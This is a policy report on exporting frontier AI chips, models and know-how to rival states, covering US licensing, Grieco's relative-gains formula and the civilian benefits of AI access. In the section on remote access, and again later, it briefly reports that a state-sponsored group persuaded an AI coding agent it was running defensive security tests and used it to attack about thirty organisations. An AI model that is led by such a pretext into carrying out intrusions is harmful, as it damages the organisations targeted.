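# Spreading Frontier AI to Rival States: Benefits and Strategic Costs

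## What frontier AI exports are and who decides on them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, along with the chips and methods that developers need to build and run them. Companies in the United States and China produce nearly all such models. Governments use export controls to regulate some of the ways foreigners can obtain them. These laws require a government licence before certain goods, software or services go to foreign users.

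The hardest licensing decisions concern rival states, which the exporter treats as strategic adversaries. Suppose Nvidia, the American company that leads the world in AI chips, applies to ship several thousand of its H200 processors to a Chinese internet company. If US officials approve, Nvidia earns revenue and the buyer can offer its customers better services. But the chips also add to the computing power, or compute, that Chinese developers are using to try to catch up with American ones, and the army or the police may end up using some of it. If the officials refuse, they avoid those risks, but Nvidia loses the revenue, the buyer is left to Chinese chipmakers, and China may retaliate.

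In a 2024 rule on data centres, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that issues export licences, called AI a "quintessential dual-use technology", one with both civilian and military uses. BIS wrote that AI could widen access to health care, education and food. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) listed better weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the dangers.

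### Six things a country can export

Frontier AI exports include at least six different things, though chips get most of the attention. The most important difference is whether the recipient can train new models (build them by running vast amounts of data through many chips) or can only use models that someone else has trained. An exporter will also want to know whether it can observe the use and withdraw access.

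Chipmaking tools are the exports furthest upstream in the AI supply chain. A state with enough of these machines, and the skill to run them, can make its own AI chips and no longer needs anyone's licence to get them. The supplier cannot repossess a machine, though it can withhold parts and service. The supplier's engineers also learn from working in foreign factories. American controls on US persons forced companies to pull staff out of Chinese chip plants, and Triolo, in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, argues that US companies now know far less about what happens there. Triolo is a consultant and a critic of the controls, but this point does not depend on his other criticisms.

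A buyer who owns chips can train or run any model on them, and the seller has little way of knowing which. The seller can refuse further orders but cannot take back chips it has already sold. A Chinese company can instead rent processors in a Malaysian data centre, train a model there and take the model back to China. The data centre's operator knows how much compute the customer uses and can end the contract, although by then the customer may have its model. American rules on chip sales allowed much of this renting until a rule of November 2026 restricted it.

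With remote access to models, the developer keeps the chips and the model, and the user only sends requests and receives answers, so access is easy to cut off. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts how, in June 2026, the Commerce Department required licences before any foreign person could use the two most advanced models of Anthropic, an American developer. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign from domestic users, so it disabled both models for everyone. The developer's ability to see how its models are used has proved a weaker safeguard than its ability to cut off access. The same paper describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group convinced an Anthropic coding agent that it was doing defensive security tests and used it to target roughly thirty organisations. Anthropic could see the activity and detected it in September 2025, but a few of the intrusions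 had already succeeded. Users can also collect a model's answers in bulk and train their own model on them, a technique called distillation.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run and modify the model privately and indefinitely. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and China is a leading exporter of such open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. Finally, know-how covers training methods, engineering experience and the people who take both from one employer to another.

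| What the exporter supplies | Can the recipient train new models? | Can the exporter see the use? | Can the exporter withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking tools | Yes, after making its own chips | Partly, while its engineers service the tools | No, but it can stop parts and service |
| Chips | Yes, with enough of them | Hardly | No, but it can stop further sales |
| Remote access to chips | Yes | Partly: the customer and the amount of compute | Yes, but not the models already trained |
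| Remote access to models | No, apart from distillation | Yes, if it keeps and checks records | Yes, within days |
| Model weights | It can alter the model; building a new one takes chips | No | No |
| Know-how | Yes, if it has chips | No | No |

The line between training and use is less firm than the table suggests. The first American controls, in October 2022, targeted chips for training. Nvidia then designed chips to fit under the limits, including the H20, which US officials later concluded was very good at inference, the running of finished models. Inference had meanwhile become more valuable, because models that reason at length or carry out tasks for users as agents need a great deal of it. For this reason, The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes the H20 as the last hardware chokepoint for supporters of controls. Even a chip fit only for running models can add a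 good deal to what a rival can do.

### How a US licence works

The Export Control Reform Act, which Congress passed in 2018 as part of that year's defence bill, authorises the Commerce Department to keep a list of controlled items and require licences for them. Whether an AI chip is on the list depends on technical measures such as total processing performance, a score for how much calculation a chip can do. US jurisdiction also covers many goods made abroad with American technology, which matters because factories in Taiwan make most of the chips that American companies design.

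An exporter first checks whether its product is on the list and whether the destination, buyer or intended use triggers a licence requirement. If so, it applies to BIS, which reviews the application with other agencies and approves or refuses it. Officials decide under a stated review policy, and two policies matter most here. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse unless the applicant shows why its sale deserves an exception. Under "case-by-case review", they have no default answer and may approve or refuse the sale after weighing the particular chip, buyer and use.

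The choice of policy affects how many companies apply, because few bother when they expect a refusal. When BIS moved the H200 and similar chips for China from the first policy to the second in January 2026, it estimated in the Federal Register (2026) that this change alone would bring 100 more applications a year.

BIS can also change its export rules quickly. The 2018 act exempts it from the usual duty to publish a proposal and take public comments before a rule takes effect. It can even impose a licence requirement by writing to individual companies, as it did in April 2025, when letters to Nvidia, AMD and Intel stopped sales that earlier rules had allowed.

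The chip rules identify rival states using a legal category called Country Group D:5. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the group consists of the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and that for this purpose China includes Hong Kong. The rules add Macau by name. Russia, Iran and North Korea are also in the group, but only China has companies near the frontier of AI, so most of the argument is about China. The licence requirement depends on ownership as well as location, so a subsidiary in Singapore with a parent company in Beijing needs a licence just as the parent does.

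### The 2025 Framework for AI Diffusion

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which sorted all countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies, including Britain and Japan, could obtain advanced chips with few limits. Most other countries fell into a middle tier, with caps on the total compute each could import and ways for trusted data-centre operators to get more. The third tier held the arms-embargoed states and Macau, for which BIS would continue to deny export licences by default.

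The framework also introduced a control on the weights of certain advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers keep the weights private. The Bureau of Industry and Security set the threshold at 10^26 computing operations used in training. The control did not cover open-weight models, since foreigners could download them anyway.

The chip provisions changed little for rival states, because the United States already denied them the best chips. The new burden fell on middle-tier countries, through which chips might leak to China, and the protests came from companies and friendly governments. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. The formal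 repeal took another eighteen months, until November 2026, and Morrison Foerster notes that companies could not be sure in the meantime which parts still applied. The repeal also removed model weights from the control list.

### Timeline, October 2022 to December 2026

Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) and Triolo document most of the steps up to January 2026.

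- October 2022: The Commerce Department restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China, and limits the help US persons may give to Chinese chip plants.
- October 2023: It lowers the performance limits to catch chips that Nvidia had redesigned for China.
- December 2024: It adds more chipmaking tools and many more Chinese companies to its lists.
- January 2025: It issues the Framework for AI Diffusion.
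- 4 April 2025: China starts to require export licences for seven rare earth elements and magnets.
- April 2025: The Commerce Department stops sales of the H20 to China.
- May 2025: It announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Framework.
- July 2025: Nvidia announces that the US government will license the H20 after all.
- 9 October 2025: China widens its rare-earth controls, then suspends the expansion.
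- December 2025: President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to China.
- 12 January 2026: The House of Representatives passes the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to cloud services.
- 15 January 2026: Case-by-case review of H200 exports to China takes effect.
- June 2026: The Commerce Department requires licences for foreign use of Anthropic's top models.
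- July 2026: Members of Congress move to add three chip-control bills to the annual defence bill.
- August 2026: The first H200s arrive in China under Chinese import licences.
- 17 November 2026: Nvidia announces that it no longer ships these chips to China.
- 19 November 2026: The remote-access rule takes effect and formally repeals the Diffusion Framework.
- 3 December 2026: The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee backs the chip-control bills.

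### Who has a say

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally decides on exports, but in practice both its rules and its licences respond to pressure from above. The president announced the H200 policy on social media a month before BIS turned it into a rule. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) discloses that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule and directed BIS to issue it. On individual licences, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. If so, licences are reviewed "case by case" but with less scrutiny than that term implies.

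Congress wrote the law that gives BIS its powers and can take some of them back, as many members want to do. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025 and compared chips to missiles, whose sale abroad Congress already reviews. According to Mayer Brown, that version would have given Congress 30 days' notice before BIS could license an advanced chip for China or six other destinations. The version now on its way into the defence bill goes further. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. Senator Tim Scott supports the package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cites Politico. His support makes the package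 more likely to pass as part of the defence bill, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

Chipmakers influence exports through what they design and whether they sell it. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the third quarter of 2026, then stopped shipping them although it still had US approval, according to a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). AI companies choose which customers may use their models and whether to publish weights. They also lobby, as Anthropic, which does not sell chips, did in March 2025 when it urged the White House to keep strict controls on chips for China. Allied governments matter most for chipmaking tools, since Dutch and Japanese companies make many of them. The Cairo Review describes both countries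 as unwilling participants in the 2022 controls.

The recipient's government can also block exports, and China has done so. The day after the H200 rule took effect in the United States, Mayer Brown cited reports that Chinese customs had temporarily stopped clearing the chips and that officials had told companies to buy them only if necessary. Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, reported that Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived. The Chinese government wants an industry that does not depend on a supplier whose rules can change by letter, and every imported chip means one fewer order for a domestic maker. But its developers are short of compute today. Analysts consulted by Feng (2026) in *Game-changer?* saw its decision to admit some H200s as temporary relief for that shortage, with self-sufficiency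 still the goal. The import terms are consistent with that view, since China licensed the imports case by case and required ByteDance and Tencent to keep most of their US-approved allowance, up to 100,000 chips each, outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

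## Absolute and relative gains

The H200 trade could have been profitable for both countries, but both governments limited it. A state's absolute gain is how much better off a deal leaves it, and its relative gain is how much more or less it gains than the other side. In ordinary trade theory, a buyer and a seller make a deal because both gain, and it doesn't matter which gains more. Between rival states, relative gains can matter a great deal, and a state may turn down a profitable deal because it fears what the other side could do with the larger share.

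Governments acted on this fear long before scholars theorized about it. In 1076, China's Song court banned exports of saltpetre and sulphur, two ingredients of gunpowder, to the neighbouring states of Liao and Western Xia (Alekseev and Lin, *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict*, 2025).

### Grieco's formula

The modern theory grew out of an argument among scholars of international relations in the 1980s. Liberal institutionalists held that states could cooperate without a world government to enforce their promises. They relied on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a teaching essay, describes a version in which each player loses 1 point a round if both cooperate and 5 if both cheat. Over three rounds,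 each loses 3 points if both always cooperate and 15 if both always cheat, so players who expect to meet again have good reason to keep their bargains.

Players in this game care only about their own scores. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, replied for the realists, who think that states cannot afford to be so relaxed. With no government above it, each state must look after its own safety, and a partner that gains more today may be a more dangerous enemy later. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, quotes Grieco's view that a state's fundamental goal is "to prevent others from achieving advances in their relative capabilities". Grieco expressed the idea in a formula:

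U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own gain from the deal and W is its partner's gain, so W − V is the gap between them. The coefficient k measures how sensitive the state is to that gap, and U is the deal's value to the state after accounting for it. The gap lowers U if the partner gains more and raises U if the state does. Grieco thought k was above zero even between allies. He expected it to be higher when the partner was an old adversary or could easily turn its gains into power.

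Suppose a chip export would bring the exporter a gain of 4 and its rival a gain of 10, in arbitrary units. The gap is 6, so at k = 0.5 the exporter subtracts 3 and the deal is worth 1. At k = 0.8 it subtracts 4.8 and the deal is worth −0.8, so the exporter refuses although it would have profited. The break-even value of k is the exporter's gain divided by the gap, here 4/6, or about 0.67. Two officials who agree on every fact about the sale can therefore disagree about the licence if one is more worried about the rival.

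Under Grieco's formula, states accept more deals than his prose suggests. He wrote that a state will stay out of an arrangement if it expects its partner to gain more. But under the formula, a state with k = 0.5 will accept any deal in which its partner gains up to three times as much as it does, and even a state with k = 1 will accept up to twice as much. Lieshout gives an example in which one state gains 25, the other gains 60 and k is 0.7. According to Grieco's prose, the first state should refuse, but the formula gives the deal a positive value of 0.5, so it should accept. The formula is the better guide for export policy, since governments routinely accept unequal deals.

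Lieshout's other objection, which matters more for chips, is that Grieco did not say what each side would have without a deal, and a gain only means something in comparison with that. Lieshout points out that a state may loathe that an ally will profit more than it does from an alliance, and still sign if the alternative is destruction by a common enemy. In the chip example, suppose that after a refusal the rival could get 7 of its 10 units of benefit from its own chipmakers. The export then adds only 3 units to what the rival would have had anyway, so the exporter gains more than the rival does. At k = 0.8 the deal is now worth 4.8 instead of −0.8, although the exporter is as worried about the rival as before. Some disputes that sound like disagreements about how far to trust China are really about how good Chinese chips are and how soon they will improve.

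### What makes a state worry about the gap

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, explained k by the situation a state is in rather than by its temperament, so realists need not simply assume a high value and liberals a low one. As the teaching essay points out, economists treat firms similarly. They assume that a monopolist and a firm with many competitors both want profit, and explain their different behavior by the competition each faces.

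The states in Powell's model care only about their own welfare. They trade, and afterwards either may use force against the other. If an attacker would lose more from war than it could win, a state that has fallen behind need not fear the gap, and both can trade for their own benefit. If the losses from war are low enough to make it worth considering, the state that gained more can use its advantage to take what the other has. A state that foresees this will refuse the unequal trade. A state that might not survive to later rounds also has little reason to be reassured by the prospect of them, on which liberals had based their case for cooperation.

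Invented numbers can illustrate how to estimate k. Suppose the gap of 6 raises the rival's chance of winning a war by ten percentage points, and the exporter would lose 100 if defeated. If the chance of a war is p, the exporter's expected loss from the gap is 10p. In Grieco's formula this loss is 6k, so k equals 10p/6. A 40% chance of war gives k = 0.67, the break-even value. A 6% chance gives k = 0.1, and the export is then worth 3.4, nearly its full commercial value. Only years of exports could shift the odds of winning this much, so the gain of 4 would have to be the total for those years.

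A stronger rival can use its advantage to make threats, steal secrets or disrupt networks, and it is more likely to do those things than to invade. A fuller estimate of k would add up all of these actions along with war, each with its own probability and harm. The risk of actions short of war is one reason why two nuclear-armed states may still care about the gap between them, even though all-out war would be ruinous for both.

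Trade figures offer some support for Powell. Alekseev and Lin studied dual-use goods over several decades and found that countries in the same Cold War bloc traded more of them with each other than otherwise expected. In 1990 the effect was as large as that of a 40% subsidy. It shrank after the Cold War, and then the war in Ukraine reversed half of the decline. This is roughly what one would expect if k rises and falls with the danger of conflict. But companies may also avoid unfriendly countries on their own, for fear of sanctions or broken supply chains, so this is not a clean measurement.

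Alekseev and Lin also estimated how much the United States values victory in a conflict with China. They assumed that the government sets the defence budget so that one more dollar for the military is worth as much as a dollar left with households. On that assumption, US military spending implies that the country values victory at about 2.5 times its annual GDP. The estimate is sensitive to assumptions about existing weapons stocks. It also reflects the priorities implied by American budgets, which may differ from the harm a defeat would actually do.

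Two states can worry about each other's gains even if neither is an aggressor. James Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* shows in a model how this can happen. A state that buys arms for deterrence has less left to enjoy in peacetime, so it has less to lose by fighting. That gives its rival a reason to arm more, and the cycle repeats, even when both states are certain of each other's aims. China and the United States could each see their own AI programme as a precaution and still have good reason to worry about the other's gains.

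The number of competitors also affects k. Duncan Snidal argued in 1991 that relative gains are a serious obstacle to cooperation between two states but a much smaller one when there are more. A state that refuses a deal with one rival also gives up a chance to pull ahead of everyone else. If the chip example includes a third state that takes no part in the sale and gains nothing, the exporter falls 6 behind the buyer but moves 4 ahead of the third state. If it worries equally about both, its average shortfall is 1, and at k = 0.8 the deal is worth 3.2 instead of −0.8.

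Mosher (2003) disputes this result, arguing in part that states compare their gains as percentages, whereas Snidal assumed they compare amounts. The distinction matters when the two sides differ in size. If an exporter has ten times as much compute as its rival, a shipment equal to 1% of the exporter's stock increases the rival's by 10%.

In line with Snidal's reasoning, *Trading with the Enemy* (Liberman 1996) predicted that worries about relative gains would not hold back economic cooperation after the Cold War, partly because there would be many powers and shifting alliances. The American chip controls of October 2022 are hard to reconcile with that forecast, but they fit the theory behind it, because only two countries lead in frontier AI. The case for refusing a sale weakens as other countries become able to supply what the leader withholds. Liberman also warned that economic conflict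 can make a rival more threatening, so refusing one sale may raise k in the formula for every later sale.

### Why a chipmaker and its government can disagree

Nvidia collects the profits from its exports while the whole country bears the danger, so the exporter is not the single actor assumed so far. The political scientist Joanne Gowa built a theory of trade on this point in work published from the late 1980s on. Trade lets a country use its workers and capital more efficiently, which frees some of them for military purposes. Trading with an adversary therefore harms a country's own security. Economists would call this harm an externality because it falls on people outside the deal, as pollution does, and a private seller has no reason to include it in the price.

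Suppose that 3 of the exporter's 4 units of gain are the chipmaker's profit and the rest goes to its suppliers and the tax authorities. At k = 0.8, the country loses 0.8 from the sale, but the company earns 3. The company will want to sell at any value of k, because its shareholders bear only a small part of the security cost. Even a company that cared about the country's security would achieve little by refusing an order if a competitor took it. Gowa's argument explains why governments rather than sellers have to set the limits, and why a chipmaker's eagerness to sell is weak evidence that a sale is safe.

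The security cost can be larger than the gains from trade. *Trade and Insecure Resources* (Garfinkel, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2013) models countries that trade while disputing land, oil or water. At some world prices, free trade makes the disputed resource so much more worth fighting over that the extra spending on arms outweighs the benefits of trade. One or all of the rivals would then be better off without trade.

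Trade with allies has a positive externality, because a stronger ally adds to a state's own security. Private companies therefore have too little reason to trade with allies, just as they have too much reason to trade with adversaries. The tiers of the 2025 Diffusion Framework roughly followed this logic.

Governments could tax exports of dual-use goods, much as they tax pollution, instead of banning them. Alekseev and Lin work out the best rate for such a tax, using American chips as an example. They suppose that about 20 cents' worth of every dollar of chips sold to China ends up with the Chinese military and about 10 cents' worth returns to American buyers inside electronics. A tax makes chips more expensive for the Chinese military, but it also makes phones and computers more expensive for Americans. The best rate depends on the balance between those two shares and on how tense relations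 are. It is lower if China can easily replace American chips with its own, because the tax then does less to hold back the military. If a government can only choose between free sale and a ban, it should choose the ban once the ideal tax is high enough.

Private interests can also favour restricting exports. Anthropic, which lobbied for strict chip controls, would face stronger competition if Chinese developers had more chips. Its security arguments may still be right, but officials have as much reason to check them independently as they do Nvidia's arguments for selling.

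### Civilian gain and convertible power

In Grieco's formula, W includes everything the rival gains. A cured patient and a better missile can add the same amount to W, although only the missile threatens the exporter. It helps to divide W into C, the gain to civilian life, and P, the power the rival can turn against the exporter.

*Output Insecurity and Ownership Disputes as Barriers to Technology Diffusion* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2022) gives this division a firmer basis with a model of two countries, one with better technology than the other. Each country splits its resources between "butter", meaning consumer goods, and "guns", which it can use to seize some of the other's butter. First the leader decides whether to offer its technology and the laggard decides whether to accept. Then both decide how much to arm.

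If the technology only improves butter production, the leader always gains when the laggard gets better at it. The laggard now gives up more butter for each worker it assigns to making arms, so it arms less. If the technology improves the production of both guns and butter, both countries arm more. The leader may then lose from the transfer, particularly if the laggard started far behind and output is easy to seize. The model covers a single period, so it leaves out the value of staying ahead in later years, which is a large part of the case against selling chips to a near-equal such as China.

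Gowa would be less confident that civilian technology is harmless, because she argues that any efficiency gain frees resources and that a government can tax a richer economy to pay for a larger army. In the model of Camacho and colleagues, better civilian technology draws resources away from the army. Both effects are plausible, and which one is larger depends on how the rival's government spends its new income. The benign result also depends on the technology having no use in making arms, which is true of few technologies. So C is not always harmless, but unlike the direct threat from P, the threat from C is indirect and slow, and C may even make the rival less threatening.

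If k applies only to P, the formula becomes U = V − kP. (A full account would also add any power the exporter gains from the sale, which is set at zero here.) The table below applies this formula to three kinds of export, with the chip appearing twice. In every row V is 4, W is 10 and k is 0.8, so U would be −0.8 each time under Grieco's original formula, and the exporter would reject every sale. The values of C and P are invented.

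| Export | Civilian gain (C) | Convertible power (P) | Value to the exporter (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical model | 9.5 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| General-purpose chip, mostly civilian benefit | 7 | 3 | 1.6 |
| General-purpose chip, mostly military benefit | 4 | 6 | −0.8 |
| Tool for finding software flaws | 2 | 8 | −2.4 |

If a medical model can only read scans, refusing to export it would mostly deprive patients. P is still above zero, because some of the people it keeps healthy work in arms factories. An exporter that cared about the patients for their own sake would have a further reason to sell. This case for exporting depends on the model being narrow. A frontier model that can advise a doctor can usually also write code and help with weapons research, so an exporter that offers the whole model has to count all of those uses in P.

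The chip is the difficult case because officials know so little about how buyers use their chips that they have to guess at P. With these numbers, the exporter should sell if P is below 5, half of the rival's total gain, and refuse if it is above. If the 20 cents in Alekseev and Lin's illustration were a guide, P would be 2 and the sale would be worth 2.4. But the military's share of purchases may be a poor guide to its share of the benefit, since the army could use a model that an internet company trained on its own chips.

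Alekseev and Lin ranked physical goods by military use on a scale from zero to one. They traced what the US military buys, directly and through its suppliers, and adjusted for how easily buyers can find substitutes. Their score matches official lists of dual-use goods much better than a simple count of military sales does. It would be less useful for a trained model, which any number of users can copy without buying anything.

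Banks and hospitals can use a tool that finds software flaws to repair their systems, and if they run the same software as companies in the exporting country, the repairs protect those companies too. But a spy agency can keep the flaws it finds secret and use them to break in. It can do this quickly and without a factory, and the exporter's own networks are an obvious target. The Chinese state-sponsored group that misused Anthropic's coding agent needed only access to the model. Selling such a tool makes sense only if the exporter has a strong reason to think that defenders will gain more from it than intruders.

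China faces the same calculation with its own exports. According to Alekseev and Lin, rare-earth magnets made in Chengdu go into the radars of American F-35 fighters and the seats of Tesla cars. To Chinese officials, the car seats are C and the radars are P, but a magnet maker that sells to both has no more reason than Nvidia to consider the harm to national security. China's licence requirement for such magnets lets officials ask who the buyer is.

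## What access brings to ordinary people in a rival state

The formula U = V − kP leaves out C, the gain to civilian life in the rival state. Many people think C should count. They argue that frontier AI brings large benefits, that people in rival states would receive those benefits if the exporter allowed it, and that their welfare matters morally wherever they live. On this view, anyone who denies them access needs a strong justification. A serious military risk could be one, so export controls can still be justified, but the burden of proof is on those who want them.

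The second premise is the most doubtful. Hundreds of millions of people in rival states already use AI, and their own governments block some foreign services they might otherwise choose.

### Measured benefits

The best recent evidence is about science. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They put most of that time back into research. But the scientists estimated their own savings, and Google, which sells AI, ran the study with researchers at MIT. All the respondents worked in the United States or Britain (Gamble, 2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*), so a chemist in Shanghai or Tehran might save more or less.

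Saving seven hours also produces less than seven hours' worth of discovery. According to Gamble, nearly half of the scientists reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. They spent a good deal of time checking AI output, and physical experiments still took as long as before. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed how 1,819 academics used ChatGPT and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Nearly all of their survey respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but this is a forecast, and the respondents were enthusiastic users.

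Sometimes AI could save much more time. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. According to Google DeepMind, he described the problem to its Co-Scientist agent in 2024, and within two days the agent ranked the team's unpublished answer first among five possible explanations. Having that idea at the start could have saved the team years, though they would still have needed to run the experiments that proved it.

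Outside science, the clearest results come from trials of particular tools. In Kenya, OpenAI and the clinic chain Penda Health compared clinicians with and without an AI assistant across nearly 40,000 patient visits. In 2025 they reported that clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, but they found no clear difference in how patients felt afterwards. At an American software company, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) found that customer-support staff with an AI assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour, and the least experienced gained the most.

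How much students learn from a chatbot depends on how they use it. World Bank researchers reported in 2025 that six weeks of teacher-supervised after-school lessons with a chatbot raised Nigerian students' test scores by about 0.3 standard deviations, a large effect for such a short course. But when Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave Turkish secondary-school students an ordinary chatbot for maths practice, the students later scored 17% lower on an exam taken without it than classmates who had not used one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this problem.

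These gains are big enough to support the first premise for AI in general, but they are much weaker evidence for frontier AI. The Kenyan assistant ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and the customer-support tool used an even older one. Anyone can now download Chinese models that are better than either, so a clinic in Tehran or Chengdu could probably get a similar benefit without American exports.

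### Who already uses AI in China, Russia and Iran

Estimates of AI use in these countries differ widely by source. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) used anonymised data from the company's own products, adjusted for each country's mix of devices and internet access. Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) reported a count published in September 2026 by the China Internet Network Information Center, a government body. For Russia, Сергеева's *Аудитория нейросетей в России выросла вдвое* (2026) gives figures from the audience-research company Mediascope.

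| Country | Microsoft's estimate, late 2025 (share of working-age people) | National figure, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 16.3% | Over 50% of the population |
| Russia | 8.0% | 55% of people over 12, each month |
| Iran | 10.7% | – |
| United States, for comparison | 28.3% | – |

AI use grew between the two sets of figures, and in Russia it more than doubled within a year, but growth cannot explain gaps this wide. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that Microsoft's coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China. The national figures are probably closer to the truth, although they may include occasional users, and a government may like to report a large number. A separate Russian poll from July 2026 supports the higher range. *Нейросети в нашей жизни*, by the state-owned pollster ВЦИОМ, found that 78% of Russian internet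 users had used AI in the past year, and 58% of those used it at least weekly. The only figure for Iran is Microsoft's uncertain estimate.

Most of this use does not depend on American companies. Microsoft estimated that DeepSeek, the free Chinese chatbot, had 89% of the market in China and 43% in Russia. By September 2026 the most popular service in Russia was the domestic Alisa AI, with 59 million monthly users, and DeepSeek came second. People can use DeepSeek without a credit card, which helps in countries that US sanctions have cut off from Western payment systems. The Russian pollster found that people judge a model partly on how well it understands Russian and life in Russia.

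People mostly use AI services for fairly simple tasks. In China, 76% of users get answers to questions, 48% make or edit images and video, and 38% work with text, according to Yicai Global's *China’s AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026). Many of these tasks do not require the best model in the world.

### What an export adds

An export's benefit should be measured by how much it adds to what people would have without it, as Lieshout argued about gains between states. Suppose, for illustration, that an American frontier model saves a scientist seven hours a week and a freely available Chinese model saves six. A scientist denied the American model would then lose one hour a week, and a million scientists would lose a million hours a week. If the rival's own rules would keep four in five of them off the American service anyway, the loss from denying access falls to 200,000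 hours a week.

How much people lose when they are denied a frontier model depends heavily on how good the substitute is. If the frontier model saves seven hours and the Chinese model saves six, they lose one hour. If the Chinese model saves five, they lose two, so the loss doubles even though the Chinese model is only one-sixth less useful. Nobody has measured this gap by giving the two kinds of model to similar groups of Chinese scientists or doctors, so both sides of the debate are guessing at the most important number.

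The trouble and expense people accept to use American models is some evidence of the models' value to them. In 2024 Chinese developers were reaching these models through virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, or paying middlemen to pass on their requests. Lu, in *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China*, took this as a sign that the Chinese alternatives were worse, even though a Chinese technology outlet estimated that they could replace OpenAI's models in 80% of common uses. It was unclear how the outlet reached that figure. Chinese models have improved a great deal since then. If they stay a few months behind, denying access to American models means that most people get each improvement a few months late. The delay matters little to someone drafting letters but is a serious loss for a patient who cannot wait.

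The gap also depends on the task and the language. A better model can matter a lot where earlier ones handled the local language badly, as in South Korea. On the Korean university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. The share of Koreans using AI rose from about 26% to 31% in the second half of 2025, the largest increase of any country in Microsoft's data. Microsoft credits the better models along with government programmes and a craze for AI-made cartoon images, so it is hard to say how much of the rise came from model quality. Chinese and Russian developers already build for their own languages. Iran has no company near the frontier, so a ban may hurt Persian speakers more than Chinese speakers.

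The same subtraction applies to the rival's army. If a Chinese model provides six-sevenths of the civilian benefit, it may provide most of the military benefit as well. Critics who say Chinese substitutes make export controls useless will therefore have trouble arguing that the controls do great harm to Chinese patients. Supporters will have trouble arguing that the controls are harmless to civilians but vital for security. But a model that is slightly better at everything may be no more useful to someone who wants a recipe or a summary, and much more useful to someone breaking into a well-defended network. Where that is true, withholding the model does ordinary users little harm and still matters strategically. Among civilians, it is least likely to be true for scientists, because they most want help with the hardest problems.

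Chips benefit civilians differently from finished models. In *Acceleration or Autonomy*, a review of the Chinese debate over the H200 chip, Wang and Delach report the argument for buying it. Supporters say Chinese companies have the ideas and the engineers, but a shortage of advanced processors slows their training and limits how widely they can offer AI services. More chips would mean more capacity for everybody, and better Chinese models later. China serves 700 million users, so it clearly has enough compute for ordinary chat. The shortage probably affects heavier work more, such as agents that run for hours. A seller also cannot be sure that civilians will get the extra capacity.

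### Bans by governments and companies

American chatbot developers do not serve China, and the Chinese government would not let them serve the public freely if they tried. GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* notes that China had long blocked the ChatGPT app. Lu cites a Nikkei Asia report from February 2023 that regulators had told companies including Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT to the public. Regulations that took effect that August require public chatbots to follow the state's content rules, and the authorities can block foreign services that don't comply. The regulations exempt companies and research institutes that use AI without offering it to the public. If American developers lifted their bans, Chinese laboratories and businesses would therefore probably gain more than ordinary households. Households would also miss out on uncensored information, one political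 benefit of foreign chatbots.

Russia is less restrictive so far. Кодачигов (2026) reports in *В России отказались от запрета зарубежных нейросетей* that the final version of Russia's AI law lets most businesses choose their models freely. The government will decide what sensitive sectors may use, and foreign systems already in place in those sectors can stay until 2032 if they keep their data in Russia.

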